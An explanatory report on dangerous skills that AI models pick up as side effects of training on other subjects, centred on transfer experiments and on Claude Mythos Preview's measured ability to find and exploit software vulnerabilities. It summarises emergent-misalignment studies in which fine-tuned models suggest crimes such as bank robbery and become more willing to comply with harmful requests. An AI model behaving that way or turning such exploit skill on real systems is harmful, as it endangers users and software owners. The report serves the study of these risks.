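# Dangerous skills that AI models gain from training on something else

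## What counts as a by-product skill

A by-product skill is an ability that improves in an AI model because of training aimed at a different ability. Most such gains are harmless and are much of the reason general-purpose models are useful, but some are dangerous. On April 7, 2026, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that could find vulnerabilities (flaws in software that an attacker could abuse) and turn them into exploits (working programs that abuse them). In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, which describes the company's own tests, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote: "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attributed the skills to "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

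If Anthropic had put hacking exercises into Mythos Preview's training, a more cautious developer could leave them out and reduce the problem. If the skills came with ordinary programming ability, leaving out such exercises would achieve little, and every company that trains a model to write good code is moving toward a model that can attack code, whether it intends to or not. However the skills arose, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the model, gives them as the main reason for withholding it from general release.

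### How training produces skills

AI models acquire their skills through training; programmers do not write them in by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual process. A model is a network of simple processing units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them whenever the output is wrong. The network picks up patterns from the data, and developers learn what it can do largely by testing it.

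Training happens in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of a very large body of text or other sequences, such as DNA. Post-training is all later training that shapes how the model behaves and what it does well. Two common forms are fine-tuning on examples, in which the model learns to imitate a smaller set of chosen answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it makes its own attempts and receives a reward for good outcomes, such as a program that passes its tests.

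By-product skills are harder to trace after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning on examples. An investigator can search a set of worked answers for security material. A reward is only a number, which carries far less information than a full answer, as *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) points out. The list of tasks may not show what a model practiced to earn the reward. For instance, a model rewarded for fixing a large program may get a lot of practice at working out how programs fail. This matters more now because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone.

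### Two conditions

A skill is a by-product of some piece of training if the developer did not choose the data or rewards in that training to improve the skill, but the model gets better at the skill when the developer adds that training and holds everything else fixed.

The condition about choice rules out targeted training, where the developer wanted the skill and selected material to produce it. The condition about cause rules out improvements that came from something other than the training in question. For example, a new model may be better at breaking into software because it is larger, has better tools, or was pretrained on more recent text, and none of that would make the skill a by-product of training on code.

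The causal condition amounts to a subtraction. Call the added training A and the skill B. Then

transfer from A to B = (score on B of the model with A) − (score on B of the same model without A).

The difference can be positive, zero or negative. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) uses the same subtraction to measure how training one trait, such as cooperativeness, shifts others, such as power-seeking.

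The hard part is producing "the same model without A" for comparison. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) show how much work this takes in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a study of bad behavior rather than skills. They fine-tuned eight models on thirteen sets of harmful or faulty answers. For twelve of the sets, they also trained a second copy of each model on acceptable answers to the same prompts, with the same settings and random seed. Any difference between the two copies then has to come from the answers, because both had the same amount of extra training in the same format. An equivalent test for hacking skill would compare a model given more code with a copy given an equal amount of some other text.

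### Three grades of evidence

Few claims about dangerous by-product skills rest on a test like that. The weakest support is a developer's statement. The developer knows what it put into the training, so its statement is some evidence of whether it meant to teach the skill. The statement is weaker evidence of what caused the skill, because nobody can determine that from a list of data sets.

Anthropic said it did not "explicitly" train Mythos Preview to have its attack skills. That would still be true if the coding tasks had included some security problems, provided nobody put them there to produce an attacker. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, retold this as the much stronger claim that Anthropic had not trained the model on security-related tasks. Anthropic came close to that claim for a later model. Its *System Card*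 (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, states that the company "did not deliberately train" the model on cybersecurity tasks and that any such skill "likely" comes from general improvement. Anthropic used the same "likely" about Claude Sonnet 5. The hedge is appropriate because the company is reporting what it did but guessing at what caused the result.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic describes the training data of Mythos Preview as a "proprietary mix" of public information, public and private data sets, and text generated by other models. It doesn't break the data down by subject or list the tasks used in reinforcement learning. Developers have commercial reasons to withhold these details, and they may also prefer to describe a dangerous skill as a side effect of progress rather than something they chose. This doesn't show that their account is false, but it is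 a reason to seek further evidence.

Comparing released models is somewhat better, since anyone with access can repeat the tests. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was nearly as good as a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5, at finding vulnerabilities but clearly worse at exploiting them. In *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributes that gap partly to training that Opus 5 did not get, but suspects that model size is also key. Because released models differ in size, data and post-training all at once, comparing their scores can't show which difference caused a gap.

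Controlled experiments, which change one thing and leave the rest alone, are the only direct evidence about cause, but their results may not generalize. Researchers outside the large companies mostly work with smaller models whose weights are public, and they often train each combination only once, as both Domingues and colleagues and Hunter and colleagues did. Some evidence suggests that results hold across models. When Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned three models on the same traits, the side effects in one model correlated with those in the others at about 0.7, where 1 would be perfect agreement. However, that figure is for traits, not skills, and none of the three models was near the frontier.

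### Four ideas that are easy to confuse with it

A skill is dual-use if people can use it for both good and harm, wherever it came from. Carlini and colleagues report that the improvements that made Mythos Preview better at patching vulnerabilities also made it better at exploiting them, so the skill is dual-use. But if a company deliberately trained a model to find flaws for defenders, that skill would be just as useful to attackers, and it would not be a by-product because the company trained for it.

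In abrupt emergence, a skill seems to be absent in smaller models and then appears suddenly in larger ones. Researchers disagree about how much of the suddenness comes from the way they score the skill. A sudden appearance doesn't show that a skill is a by-product, since skills that a developer trained for can also appear suddenly and by-products can develop gradually. The word "emerge" is used both for sudden appearance and for arising as a by-product. When Carlini and colleagues wrote that the skills "emerged" from general improvements, they were making a claim about where the skills came from.

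Much writing about software flaws is public, so a model that reproduces a published exploit may only be recalling it. Carlini and colleagues therefore moved their tests toward flaws that nobody had reported before, which could not have been in the training text. This is a strong check against recall of a particular flaw, but the model could still have learned the general technique from security writing, so it remains unclear whether the skill is a by-product.

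Emergent misalignment needs the most explanation, because it too involves narrow training with broad, unwelcome effects. Researchers first found it by fine-tuning a model on insecure code. Wang and colleagues, a separate group, reproduced the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o, then also fine-tuned the model on wrong advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions per field. The bad behavior extended well beyond the training subject. For example, when asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first.

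Training on car advice changed what GPT-4o tended to suggest, but it did not have to teach the model that people rob banks. Two further results support that reading. Wang and colleagues produced similar behavior in the original GPT-4o without fine-tuning, by strengthening a single pattern in its internal activity that they call a "toxic persona". In a model trained on insecure code, 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misbehavior completely. Domingues and colleagues' definition requires emergent misalignment to reflect a real change in behavior and not a loss of capability, so they measure capability separately.

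Tendency and ability are harder to separate in a test score than in theory, because a model that refuses a dangerous task gets no points even if it could have done the task well. Hunter and colleagues found that training models to be more cooperative also made them more willing to comply with harmful requests, one of the strongest side effects of a benign trait in their study. Such a model could score higher on a hacking test without having learned anything about hacking. For this reason, Anthropic switches off its production safeguards when it measures cyber skill. Any experiment on by-products has to account for refusals, or it may measure willingness instead of skill.

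### Two hard examples

In 2022 scientists at a drug-discovery company described an experiment with a model that proposes new molecules. The company normally steered the model away from toxic compounds. When the scientists reversed that preference, the model proposed many compounds that it predicted to be highly toxic. People often cite the case as an example of a dangerous skill that the model's developers did not intend.

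The model's ability to design toxic molecules is not a by-product by the definition used here. A model needs some way to estimate toxicity in order to avoid it, and the developers deliberately supplied one. Seeking toxic compounds uses the same estimate with the sign changed. The case also fails the causal condition, because no new training raised the skill; the scientists changed what they asked for. This is an unusually clear case of dual use. One objection is that designing toxic molecules and estimating toxicity are different skills, and the company trained only for the second. That is partly fair, and it shows that the classification depends heavily on how the skill is described. But the step from estimating to designing was so short that calling the result a by-product would hide its origin in a skill the company trained for deliberately.

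Suppose a coding model's pretraining text happened to include security textbooks. The developer collected the text in bulk and did not specifically choose the textbooks, so the choice condition holds. Yet it seems odd to say that the model's skill at attacking software came from training on something else, when its training text covered that subject.

We can resolve this by asking what the skill is supposed to be a by-product of. The example below compares four versions of the model, trained with or without the textbooks and with or without extra code. The scores are invented and are out of 100 on a test of exploit writing.

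| | Without extra code training | With extra code training |
|---|---|---|
| Without security textbooks | 5 | 15 |
| With security textbooks | 10 | 50 |

Code training raises the score in both rows, so some of the skill is a by-product of code training even without the textbooks. But it adds 40 points with the textbooks and only 10 without them, so a developer in this imaginary case could prevent most of the gain by removing the textbooks. If the scores in the two rows had been about equal, removing the textbooks would have made little difference. Neither a developer's statement that it "did not train on" security nor a test on previously unknown flaws would show which situation applies.

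### How unrelated is unrelated?

In both examples, whether the skill counts as a by-product depends on how far it is from the training, which is a matter of degree. Writing an exploit involves reading code, noticing a mistake, writing a program and running it to see what happens, all of which are also part of ordinary programming. It is not very surprising that a better programmer makes a better attacker. It would be much more surprising if training on code improved a model's knowledge of biological viruses.

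To count only effects outside the training subject, Domingues and colleagues sorted their test questions into fifteen subjects and dropped those that matched the subject of the fine-tuning. Under that rule, a request for malware does not count as a test of distant effects in a model fine-tuned on insecure code. Dividing the questions into five subjects, or fifty, would have changed which results looked surprising. So a claim that a model learned X from "unrelated" training means little unless readers know how finely the subjects were divided.

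*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes knowledge, such as a particular fact, from capabilities, which arise when a model combines many pieces of knowledge, some of them harmless on their own. The more a dangerous capability depends on harmless knowledge, the harder it is to trace to any part of the training data.

This affects whether developers can remove the skill. Barez and colleagues warn that a model which has lost its security knowledge might rebuild an exploit from basic programming concepts, and that removing those concepts too would ruin the model for its main purpose. The skill may also be hard to foresee. Forecasts of side effects have been poor so far, at least for traits. When Hunter and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to predict how fine-tuning on one trait would shift the others, its best predictions correlated with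 the results at only about 0.35. If nobody foresees a skill, developers may not test for it. Anthropic noticed what Mythos Preview could do partly because it already ran cyber tests on its models routinely. In a field where no developer runs such tests, a dangerous skill could go unnoticed until somebody used it.

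## Experiments that train models on code or mathematics alone

Anthropic's explanation for Mythos Preview's better hacking is that the model got better at programming, which is a claim about transfer between skills. Controlled experiments are the best way to test such a claim, but the ones below all use harmless skills, mostly mathematics, programming and logic puzzles, so they can't show that practice at coding makes a model dangerous. They do show how far the benefits of training on one subject tend to extend to others, and how often the training makes a model worse at them instead.

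### Code in pretraining

Between 2022 and 2024, many researchers came to believe that training on code improves a model's reasoning as well as its programming. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the main studies. Ma and colleagues found that pretraining on a mixture of code and text improved logical, scientific and legal reasoning, with little sign of harm to other abilities. Aryabumi and colleagues got their best overall results when about a quarter of the training text was code, but a share above three quarters badly hurt performance on tasks that depend on factual knowledge. If training on code does improve reasoning in general, it could also improve dangerous skills in almost any field.

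Zhao and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had counted too much as code. Aryabumi and colleagues, for example, had included web pages in formats such as Markdown and HTML, which are mostly ordinary writing with layout marks. Zhao and colleagues therefore assembled a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and separated standalone programs from pages that mix code with explanation. They pretrained one model on everything, one without the standalone programs but with the mixed pages, and one without the mathematics. They replaced the removed text with more of the remaining text so that each model received the same amount of training.

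Training on standalone code greatly improved programming, but the model trained on it scored 14% lower on mathematics, in relative terms, than the model trained without it. The difference was negligible on grade-school problems but large on harder ones. Mathematical text raised scores on programming problems from the competition site CodeForces by 37%, but lowered them by 17% on CruxEval, which tests reasoning about what a given program does. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the earlier gains probably came from step-by-step reasoning in text, which is common in the mixed pages, rather than from programs themselves.

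Some of these effects did not recur in the four smaller models that Zhao and colleagues trained as a check. Removing code still raised the score on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, in all four. The score rose from 38.0 to 45.4 in the model with 5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). But without code, the same model did slightly worse on OlympiadBench, one of the tests where code had seemed most harmful. It also scored 1.2 on CodeForces with mathematics in its training and 5.9 without, the reverse of the main result.

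The fixed budget also limits what the experiment can show about by-products. A model trained without code sees more mathematics instead, so code may have hurt mathematical skill only by displacing mathematics from the training data. The comparison is fair for a developer deciding how to use a fixed amount of computing power. It is less useful for finding out whether code contributes to a skill, because code could help with the skill and still look harmful when it displaces something that helps more.

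### Reinforcement learning on one subject

Post-training experiments cost much less than pretraining a model. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) ran many of them in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, using two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The base version had only been pretrained, while the instruction-tuned version had also learned from examples how to follow requests. They trained each version with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming or logic puzzles alone, mostly rewarding correct final answers.

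Training on either mathematics or puzzles improved performance on the other. The base version's average on two sets of puzzles rose from 9.1 to 24.1 after training on 10,000 mathematics problems, and its MATH-500 score rose from 56.4 to 68.4 after training on puzzles about who is lying. But mathematical training usually lowered programming scores. The base version's average on two programming tests fell from 67.5 to 60.6 after training on the general mathematics problems, and to 29.6 after training on CountDown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic.

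Training on code had different effects on the two versions. The instruction-tuned version improved from 69.0 to 72.0 on MATH-500 and got better at puzzles. The base version fell from 56.4 to 50.8 on MATH-500 and from 17.9 to 13.9 on the liar puzzles, though it improved a great deal on the other puzzle set. Li, Pan and colleagues found that the base version had picked up the rigid format of the code data and often laid out its other answers in a way the marking program could not read, so some of the lost points may not reflect lost ability.

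Answer formatting can exaggerate a measured gain as well as a loss. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model trained to find counterexamples to mathematical statements rose from 13% to 55% on MATH-500 after imitating examples, and then to 65% after reinforcement learning. Much of the first gain probably came from learning the answer format rather than mathematics, because the untrained model scored low largely by not putting its answers in the required form.

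Training a model on mathematics can improve or harm its other skills, depending on the training method. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained two copies of Qwen3-14B on the same set of mathematics questions. One copy imitated worked solutions from a larger model, and the other received rewards for correct answers. Scores on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 13.0 to 52.0 with imitation and to 55.7 with rewards. On a test of following instructions, scores fell from 69.2 to 42.3 with imitation but stayed at about 70 with rewards. Programming scores fell from 29.7 to 21.9 with imitation (negative transfer) and rose to 40.6 with rewards (positive transfer).

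Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, found weaker evidence that reinforcement learning improves skills outside the training subject. They used it to train three copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, each on 40,000 problems. One copy trained on mathematics, one on programming, and one on knowledge-heavy subjects such as law and medicine. No copy improved significantly on the pooled tests from outside its own subject. Training on mathematics improved programming slightly, but the mathematics and programming copies both got worse at knowledge-heavy questions, especially financial ones. Hu and colleagues also tested 18 models released by others. Compared with the models they were trained from, these scored an average of 2.9 points higher in the subjects used for their reinforcement learning and 3.2 points lower in other subjects.

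The table shows how reinforcement learning on mathematics alone changed programming scores in these studies and in *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026). HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short programming exercises, and LiveCodeBench consists of harder competition problems. The studies ran the tests differently, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Starting model | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
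|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 70.1 → 82.0 | 64.8 → 39.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 82.9 → 78.1 | 62.8 → 53.6 | – |
| Qwen3-14B, base | – | – | 29.7 → 40.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 65.2 → 68.9 | 47.4 → 51.4 | 17.5 → 20.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, base | 58.5 → 82.9 | 44.1 → 61.1 | – |

Programming improved in most cases, and the exceptions all come from Li, Pan and colleagues. Even in their results, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B gained 12 points on one set of exercises while losing 26 on a similar set. A change in how the model laid out its answers explains this more plausibly than a loss of programming ability. The evidence that mathematics hurts coding is therefore weaker than it appears from the averages.

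The large gains in the last row also need careful interpretation. Yin and colleagues ran a comparison that most of these studies lack, training further copies of the same model on different material with the same number of prompts and the same learning procedure. One copy practiced on ordinary chat requests, and another model scored its replies for quality. It reached 82.3 on HumanEval, against 82.9 for the copy trained on mathematics, and nearly matched that copy on MATH-500 too. The chat requests covered many subjects, and some probably involved programming. Even so, the comparison shows that quite different training could produce a gain similar to the one from mathematics.

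Transfer also seems to be stronger from mathematics to code than from code to mathematics. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), small models trained to pick the best of several candidate answers in mathematics also got better at picking code, but training on code helped little with mathematics. One suggested reason is that automatic tests sometimes pass a faulty program or fail a good one, which makes the reward less reliable. If so, better tests could strengthen the transfer from code in experiments like this.

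### Learning mathematics from a teacher without mathematics questions

In ordinary distillation, a student model learns to imitate answers that a teacher model has written. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer itself and the teacher judges it one token at a time. At each point the training procedure compares the probability that each model gave to the token the student chose:

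signal = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability).

Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 0.2. If the teacher gives it 0.6, the signal is positive (about 1.1) and training makes the student more likely to choose that token in the same situation. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the signal is negative (about −1.4) and training makes the token less likely. This procedure does not check whether the final answer is right.

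*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test whether a skill could pass from teacher to student through unrelated questions. The student was the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Hu and colleagues had also used. The teacher, JustRL, was a copy of that model after a lot of reinforcement learning on mathematics. In one run, the training questions were only science questions and requests that test instruction-following, in equal parts, and the researchers had removed every science question labeled as mathematics. The student's average on five sets of mathematics problems still rose from 8.8% to 17.5%, closing about five sixths of the gap to the teacher's 19.3%. In runs that also included a substantial share of mathematics questions from the same teacher, students reached about 19%.

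Science questions often involve calculation, so the student may still have had some practice at mathematics. That explanation is much less convincing for the gains in mathematics that Li, Kong and colleagues also report from training on instruction-following requests alone. In a separate test, mathematics problems that the teacher failed in all four attempts were as useful for training as problems it always solved. The researchers infer that the student learns the teacher's way of reasoning, not its answers to particular problems.

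The effect depended heavily on whether the teacher and student descended from the same model. When they did, their most likely tokens overlapped more and more during training. With an unrelated teacher, the overlap stayed flat or shrank, and the student improved mainly on the kind of question it was trained on. For instance, when Qwen3-32B taught an unrelated 8-billion-parameter student using mathematics questions, the student's mathematics improved but its programming barely changed.

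It is debatable whether the student's mathematical skill counts as a by-product. Its training questions were not chosen to improve its mathematics, but the researchers chose a teacher that had been deliberately trained in mathematics. Either way, a developer who distills from a teacher with a dangerous skill may pass that skill on, even if the student's training includes no questions about it. Li, Kong and colleagues warn against treating the choice of questions as a safety boundary, although they did not test any dangerous skills.

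A student model picks up its teacher's weaknesses in the same way. The teacher, JustRL, was worse at science than its student, and the student scored lower on science after training than before, even when the training questions were about science.

### Four possible mechanisms

Training a model on one subject could improve its skill in another in at least four ways, and several may be at work at once. Each has different consequences for a developer who wants to prevent the model from gaining a dangerous skill as a by-product.

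Two subjects may use the same procedures, such as breaking a problem into parts or checking a result. Hu and colleagues tried to measure how similar subjects are in this respect. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 work through 1,470 tasks and had GPT-4o label each step of its reasoning as planning, calculating, checking and so on. If *p* and *q* are the shares of a given type of step in two subjects, the Jeffreys divergence between the subjects is

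J = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q),

summed over all the types of step. It is zero when the mixtures are identical and grows as they differ. It came to 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge-heavy tasks, and 0.69 between code and knowledge-heavy tasks. This fits the finding that mathematics helps programming more than it helps law or medicine. But the measure is the same in both directions and transfer is not: Hu and colleagues found that knowledge-heavy training improved mathematics, while mathematical training made knowledge-heavy tasks worse. So shared procedures cannot be the whole explanation.

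Zhao and colleagues replaced some of the mathematical text in their corpus with mathematics that set out its steps explicitly, without increasing the total. Mathematics scores rose by an average of 18%, but programming scores stayed about the same. This experiment therefore gives no sign that the explicit steps taught the model a procedure it could also use for programming. If shared procedures do explain a dangerous skill, a developer who tried to remove them would face the problem Barez and colleagues raised, that the ordinary skill needs them too.

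Training might also let a model combine abilities that it already had separately. This would be the most worrying mechanism for anyone trying to predict dangerous skills, because tests of each ability could miss the combination, but it also has the least evidence. Li, Kong and colleagues trained student models on single mathematics problems and then tested them on chains of problems, in which the answer to one feeds into the next. The students improved, but a model that gets better at single problems will complete more chains even if it has learned nothing about combining them. Improvement on single problems less easily explains why a 14-billion-parameter student became clearly better than its own teacher at the chained problems. A better test would teach two abilities separately and together, and check whether the gain from teaching them together exceeds the sum of the separate gains, as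 in the invented example of the security textbooks.

A third possibility is that pretraining has already taught the skill and post-training only brings it out. Yin and colleagues' comparison supports this, since training on chat requests and training on mathematics problems improved programming by nearly the same amount. They also found that 1,000 prompts were enough for most of the improvement in mathematics and code, and that seems far too few prompts to teach a model to program. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed their model's outputs much less than imitation did, and that the words whose use changed most were connectives such as "But" and "So". In the most extreme case, a released model that Hu and colleagues tested went from 0.5% to 77% on MBPP after reinforcement learning that used almost no outside data. That model had almost certainly learned to write simple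 programs before the reinforcement learning.

If post-training only made good answers more likely, a model without post-training should catch up when given enough attempts. Yin and colleagues allowed up to 32 attempts at each AIME problem, and the post-trained models stayed ahead throughout. This is evidence against the simplest version of the idea, though 32 attempts may be too few to reveal everything the other model could do. To the extent that the idea is right, a list of post-training tasks is little help in predicting which dangerous skills a model will have, and the content of the pretraining text matters much more.

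Finally, a model may learn general work habits, such as keeping track of its goal, using tools sensibly and checking the result. The main evidence comes from Surge AI, an American company that sells training data. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model with 122 billion parameters, on 363 long office tasks that included no software engineering. Its success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real programming jobs, rose by 5.8 points. The companion paper *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that this score rose from 20.5 to 26.3, and that the score on command-line tasks rose less, from 44.9 to 47.7. These results come from one training run, and not all the tests have confidence intervals.

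Surge AI then trained a much larger model, the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 coding tasks (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026, *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*). The model improved on all six coding tests. On one, made up of projects far longer than anything in the training, it completed 5 of 20, up from 1. Before this training, the model had often come close to succeeding. On one of the tests, its typical failed attempt passed 86% of the checks on the requested feature. In one case it built nearly the whole feature but put two functions in the wrong place, a mistake the trained model avoided.

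Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model gained little new knowledge and instead learned "a way of finishing work". It checked its work against the request more carefully. Calling this persistence would be slightly misleading, because the trained model typically took fewer steps than before on the two tests where they counted them. They reached this view by reading attempts at tasks that only the trained model had solved, which helps to explain its successes but is a poor way to find new faults. Surge AI also has a commercial interest in showing that a small amount of training data has wide effects. Still, the finding matters for hacking, since an attack on a computer network is also a long task in which one missed detail can make the whole attempt fail. Careful checking is not specific to any subject, so a developer would have no dangerous documents to remove from the training data.

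### Small models, harmless tasks and mixed results

All the models named here have 32 billion parameters or fewer, except Surge AI's two, and most of the controlled training used models with 14 billion or fewer. Frontier developers train far larger models on many subjects at once, for much longer. It is unclear which way this biases the results. Hu and colleagues found no sign that larger models transfer more widely, but they compared only four families of released models, and in one the larger model had a different starting point.

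None of the experiments measured whether a model could break into software or help make a pathogen. Two of the tests that Mehta and colleagues used include security tasks, but combine them with other tasks in a single score. Writing an exploit is arguably much closer to ordinary programming than mathematics is, so transfer from coding to hacking could be stronger than any transfer in the table. This is a guess, because similarity between subjects has not always predicted transfer, even when the subjects are harmless.

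Negative transfer was also common, from code to mathematics, from mathematics to finance, and from a weak teacher to its student. Such losses cannot be relied on to cancel out dangerous gains in a commercial model, because a developer that notices its new model has become worse at law or finance can add training on those subjects until it recovers. But developers do not correct an unwanted gain unless someone has tested for it.

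## Claude Mythos Preview and software exploitation

Anthropic and outside testers measured Mythos Preview's hacking skill directly, which none of the transfer experiments did for their models. The results are much better evidence of the model's abilities than of what caused them.

### From repairing code to attacking it

A programmer who fixes a bug has to read unfamiliar code, work out what it is supposed to do and find where it does something else. Someone looking for vulnerabilities does much the same, but concentrates on mistakes an outsider could exploit. Mythos Preview's search for vulnerabilities, as Carlini and colleagues describe it, follows the steps of ordinary debugging. The model reads a program's code, guesses where a flaw might be, runs the program to check, and adds debugging output where it helps.

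Repairing a flaw can be harder than finding it. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) explains that a repair must remove the flaw without changing what the program is meant to do, which the model may have to infer from the code. Training a model to repair software well therefore teaches it much of what it needs to find flaws. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* likewise explains that a model able to understand and modify complex software can also find and fix its vulnerabilities.

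Writing an exploit takes more skill than finding a flaw, because the exploit has to make the program go wrong in a way the attacker controls. Modern software also has layers of defenses, so an attacker often has to combine several flaws that achieve little separately. This takes planning, precision and persistence, as long programming jobs do, but it also takes specialist knowledge of the defenses, which most programmers never need. Because exploit writing is further from everyday programming than finding flaws is, a model can be good at finding flaws but bad at exploiting them.

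Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model before Mythos Preview, was much better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity. But when Anthropic asked the model to write exploits for the flaws it had found, only two of several hundred attempts worked. The attempts cost about $4,000 in total.

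### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic then turned the Firefox exercise into a standard test, described in its system card. The model gets five attempts starting from each of 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, or 250 attempts in all. It earns full marks for running its own code on the target and half marks for partial control. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control 29 more times. If that was out of 250 attempts, it produced a working exploit about 72% of the time, while Opus 4.6 had succeeded about 1% of the time at most.

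The contrast between 181 and 2 is a little misleading. Anthropic ran the test without Firefox's sandbox, a barrier that limits the damage a malicious web page can do, so these exploits would not by themselves have taken over an ordinary user's computer. Also, nearly every successful attempt relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still beat the earlier models. In total, it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited one.

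Another earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better after Anthropic removed the two flaws. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suggested that Sonnet 4.6 had identified these flaws as promising but could not turn them into exploits, and that it explored the other flaws more thoroughly without them. If so, choosing a good target and building a working exploit are separate abilities, and much of Mythos Preview's advantage was in building the exploit.

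In the Firefox test, the model is given the flaws, but in a broader test it also has to find them. Anthropic ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects, and graded the worst crash the model caused on a scale from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control of the program.

| Worst crash | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (each) | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
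| Tiers 1 and 2 | about 250–275 | 595 |
| Tiers 3 and 4 | 1 | a handful |
| Tier 5 | 0 | 10 |

Mythos Preview caused more than twice as many minor crashes as either earlier model. More importantly, it reached the highest level of severity on the scale by taking complete control of ten fully patched programs, which neither earlier model did. It gained complete control from only about one entry point in 700, though it had a single attempt at each.

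People have to judge how severe a flaw is, even when a computer can confirm the crash, so Anthropic hired security professionals to check 198 of the model's vulnerability reports. They gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published in May, describes a larger check with less favorable results. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had by then assessed 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real, but that only 62.4% deserved one of those two ratings. The model seems to overrate severity more than the first check suggested.

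### Tests by outsiders

The main independent results are in the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also tested models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for them to attack. One range imitates a company's network and requires a 32-step attack that the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

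The model did not complete a second range, which simulates an industrial site, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the first range in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. Comparing the two versions could help show what training improved the skill, but ten attempts is a small sample, and outsiders don't know what training came between them.

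Neither range had anyone defending it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had been given access. It said it could not tell how the model would do against well-defended ones.

Two months after the announcement, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI was much less sure that the model was a big advance at finding flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already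 scanned. Companies using the model reported far more flaws than before, but they were also spending far more on looking for them.

The clearest improvement was in exploitation, the skill further from ordinary programming. This is weak evidence against the view that the model got better at exploitation by getting better at programming.

### Where the skill came from

Carlini and colleagues called the model's attack skills "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". This is a developer's statement, the weakest of the three grades of evidence for cause. Comparisons between models support the claim a little, since Mythos Preview also set records on ordinary coding tests, but both skills would also have improved if Anthropic had trained for both. Carlini and colleagues reported no controlled experiment, such as a comparison with a copy given less coding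 practice. The transfer experiments on harmless skills make the claim plausible but don't establish it.

In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, Beren (2026) suspects that Anthropic did use reinforcement learning to train the model directly on attacks. Beren works on post-training but has no inside information, and calls the idea highly speculative. Beren argues that large jumps in one skill usually come from targeted training, and that Mythos Preview improved enormously at hacking, substantially at software engineering and less at most other things. Hacking also suits reinforcement learning because practice targets are plentiful and checking whether an attack worked is much easier than devising one. Anthropic already had suitable exercises from its safety tests.

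Such training is easy, but that shows only that Anthropic could have done it. Beren also wrote that Anthropic had apparently never said explicitly where the skills came from, but Carlini and colleagues had done so four days earlier. If Beren were right about the training, their statement would have to be false or very misleading.

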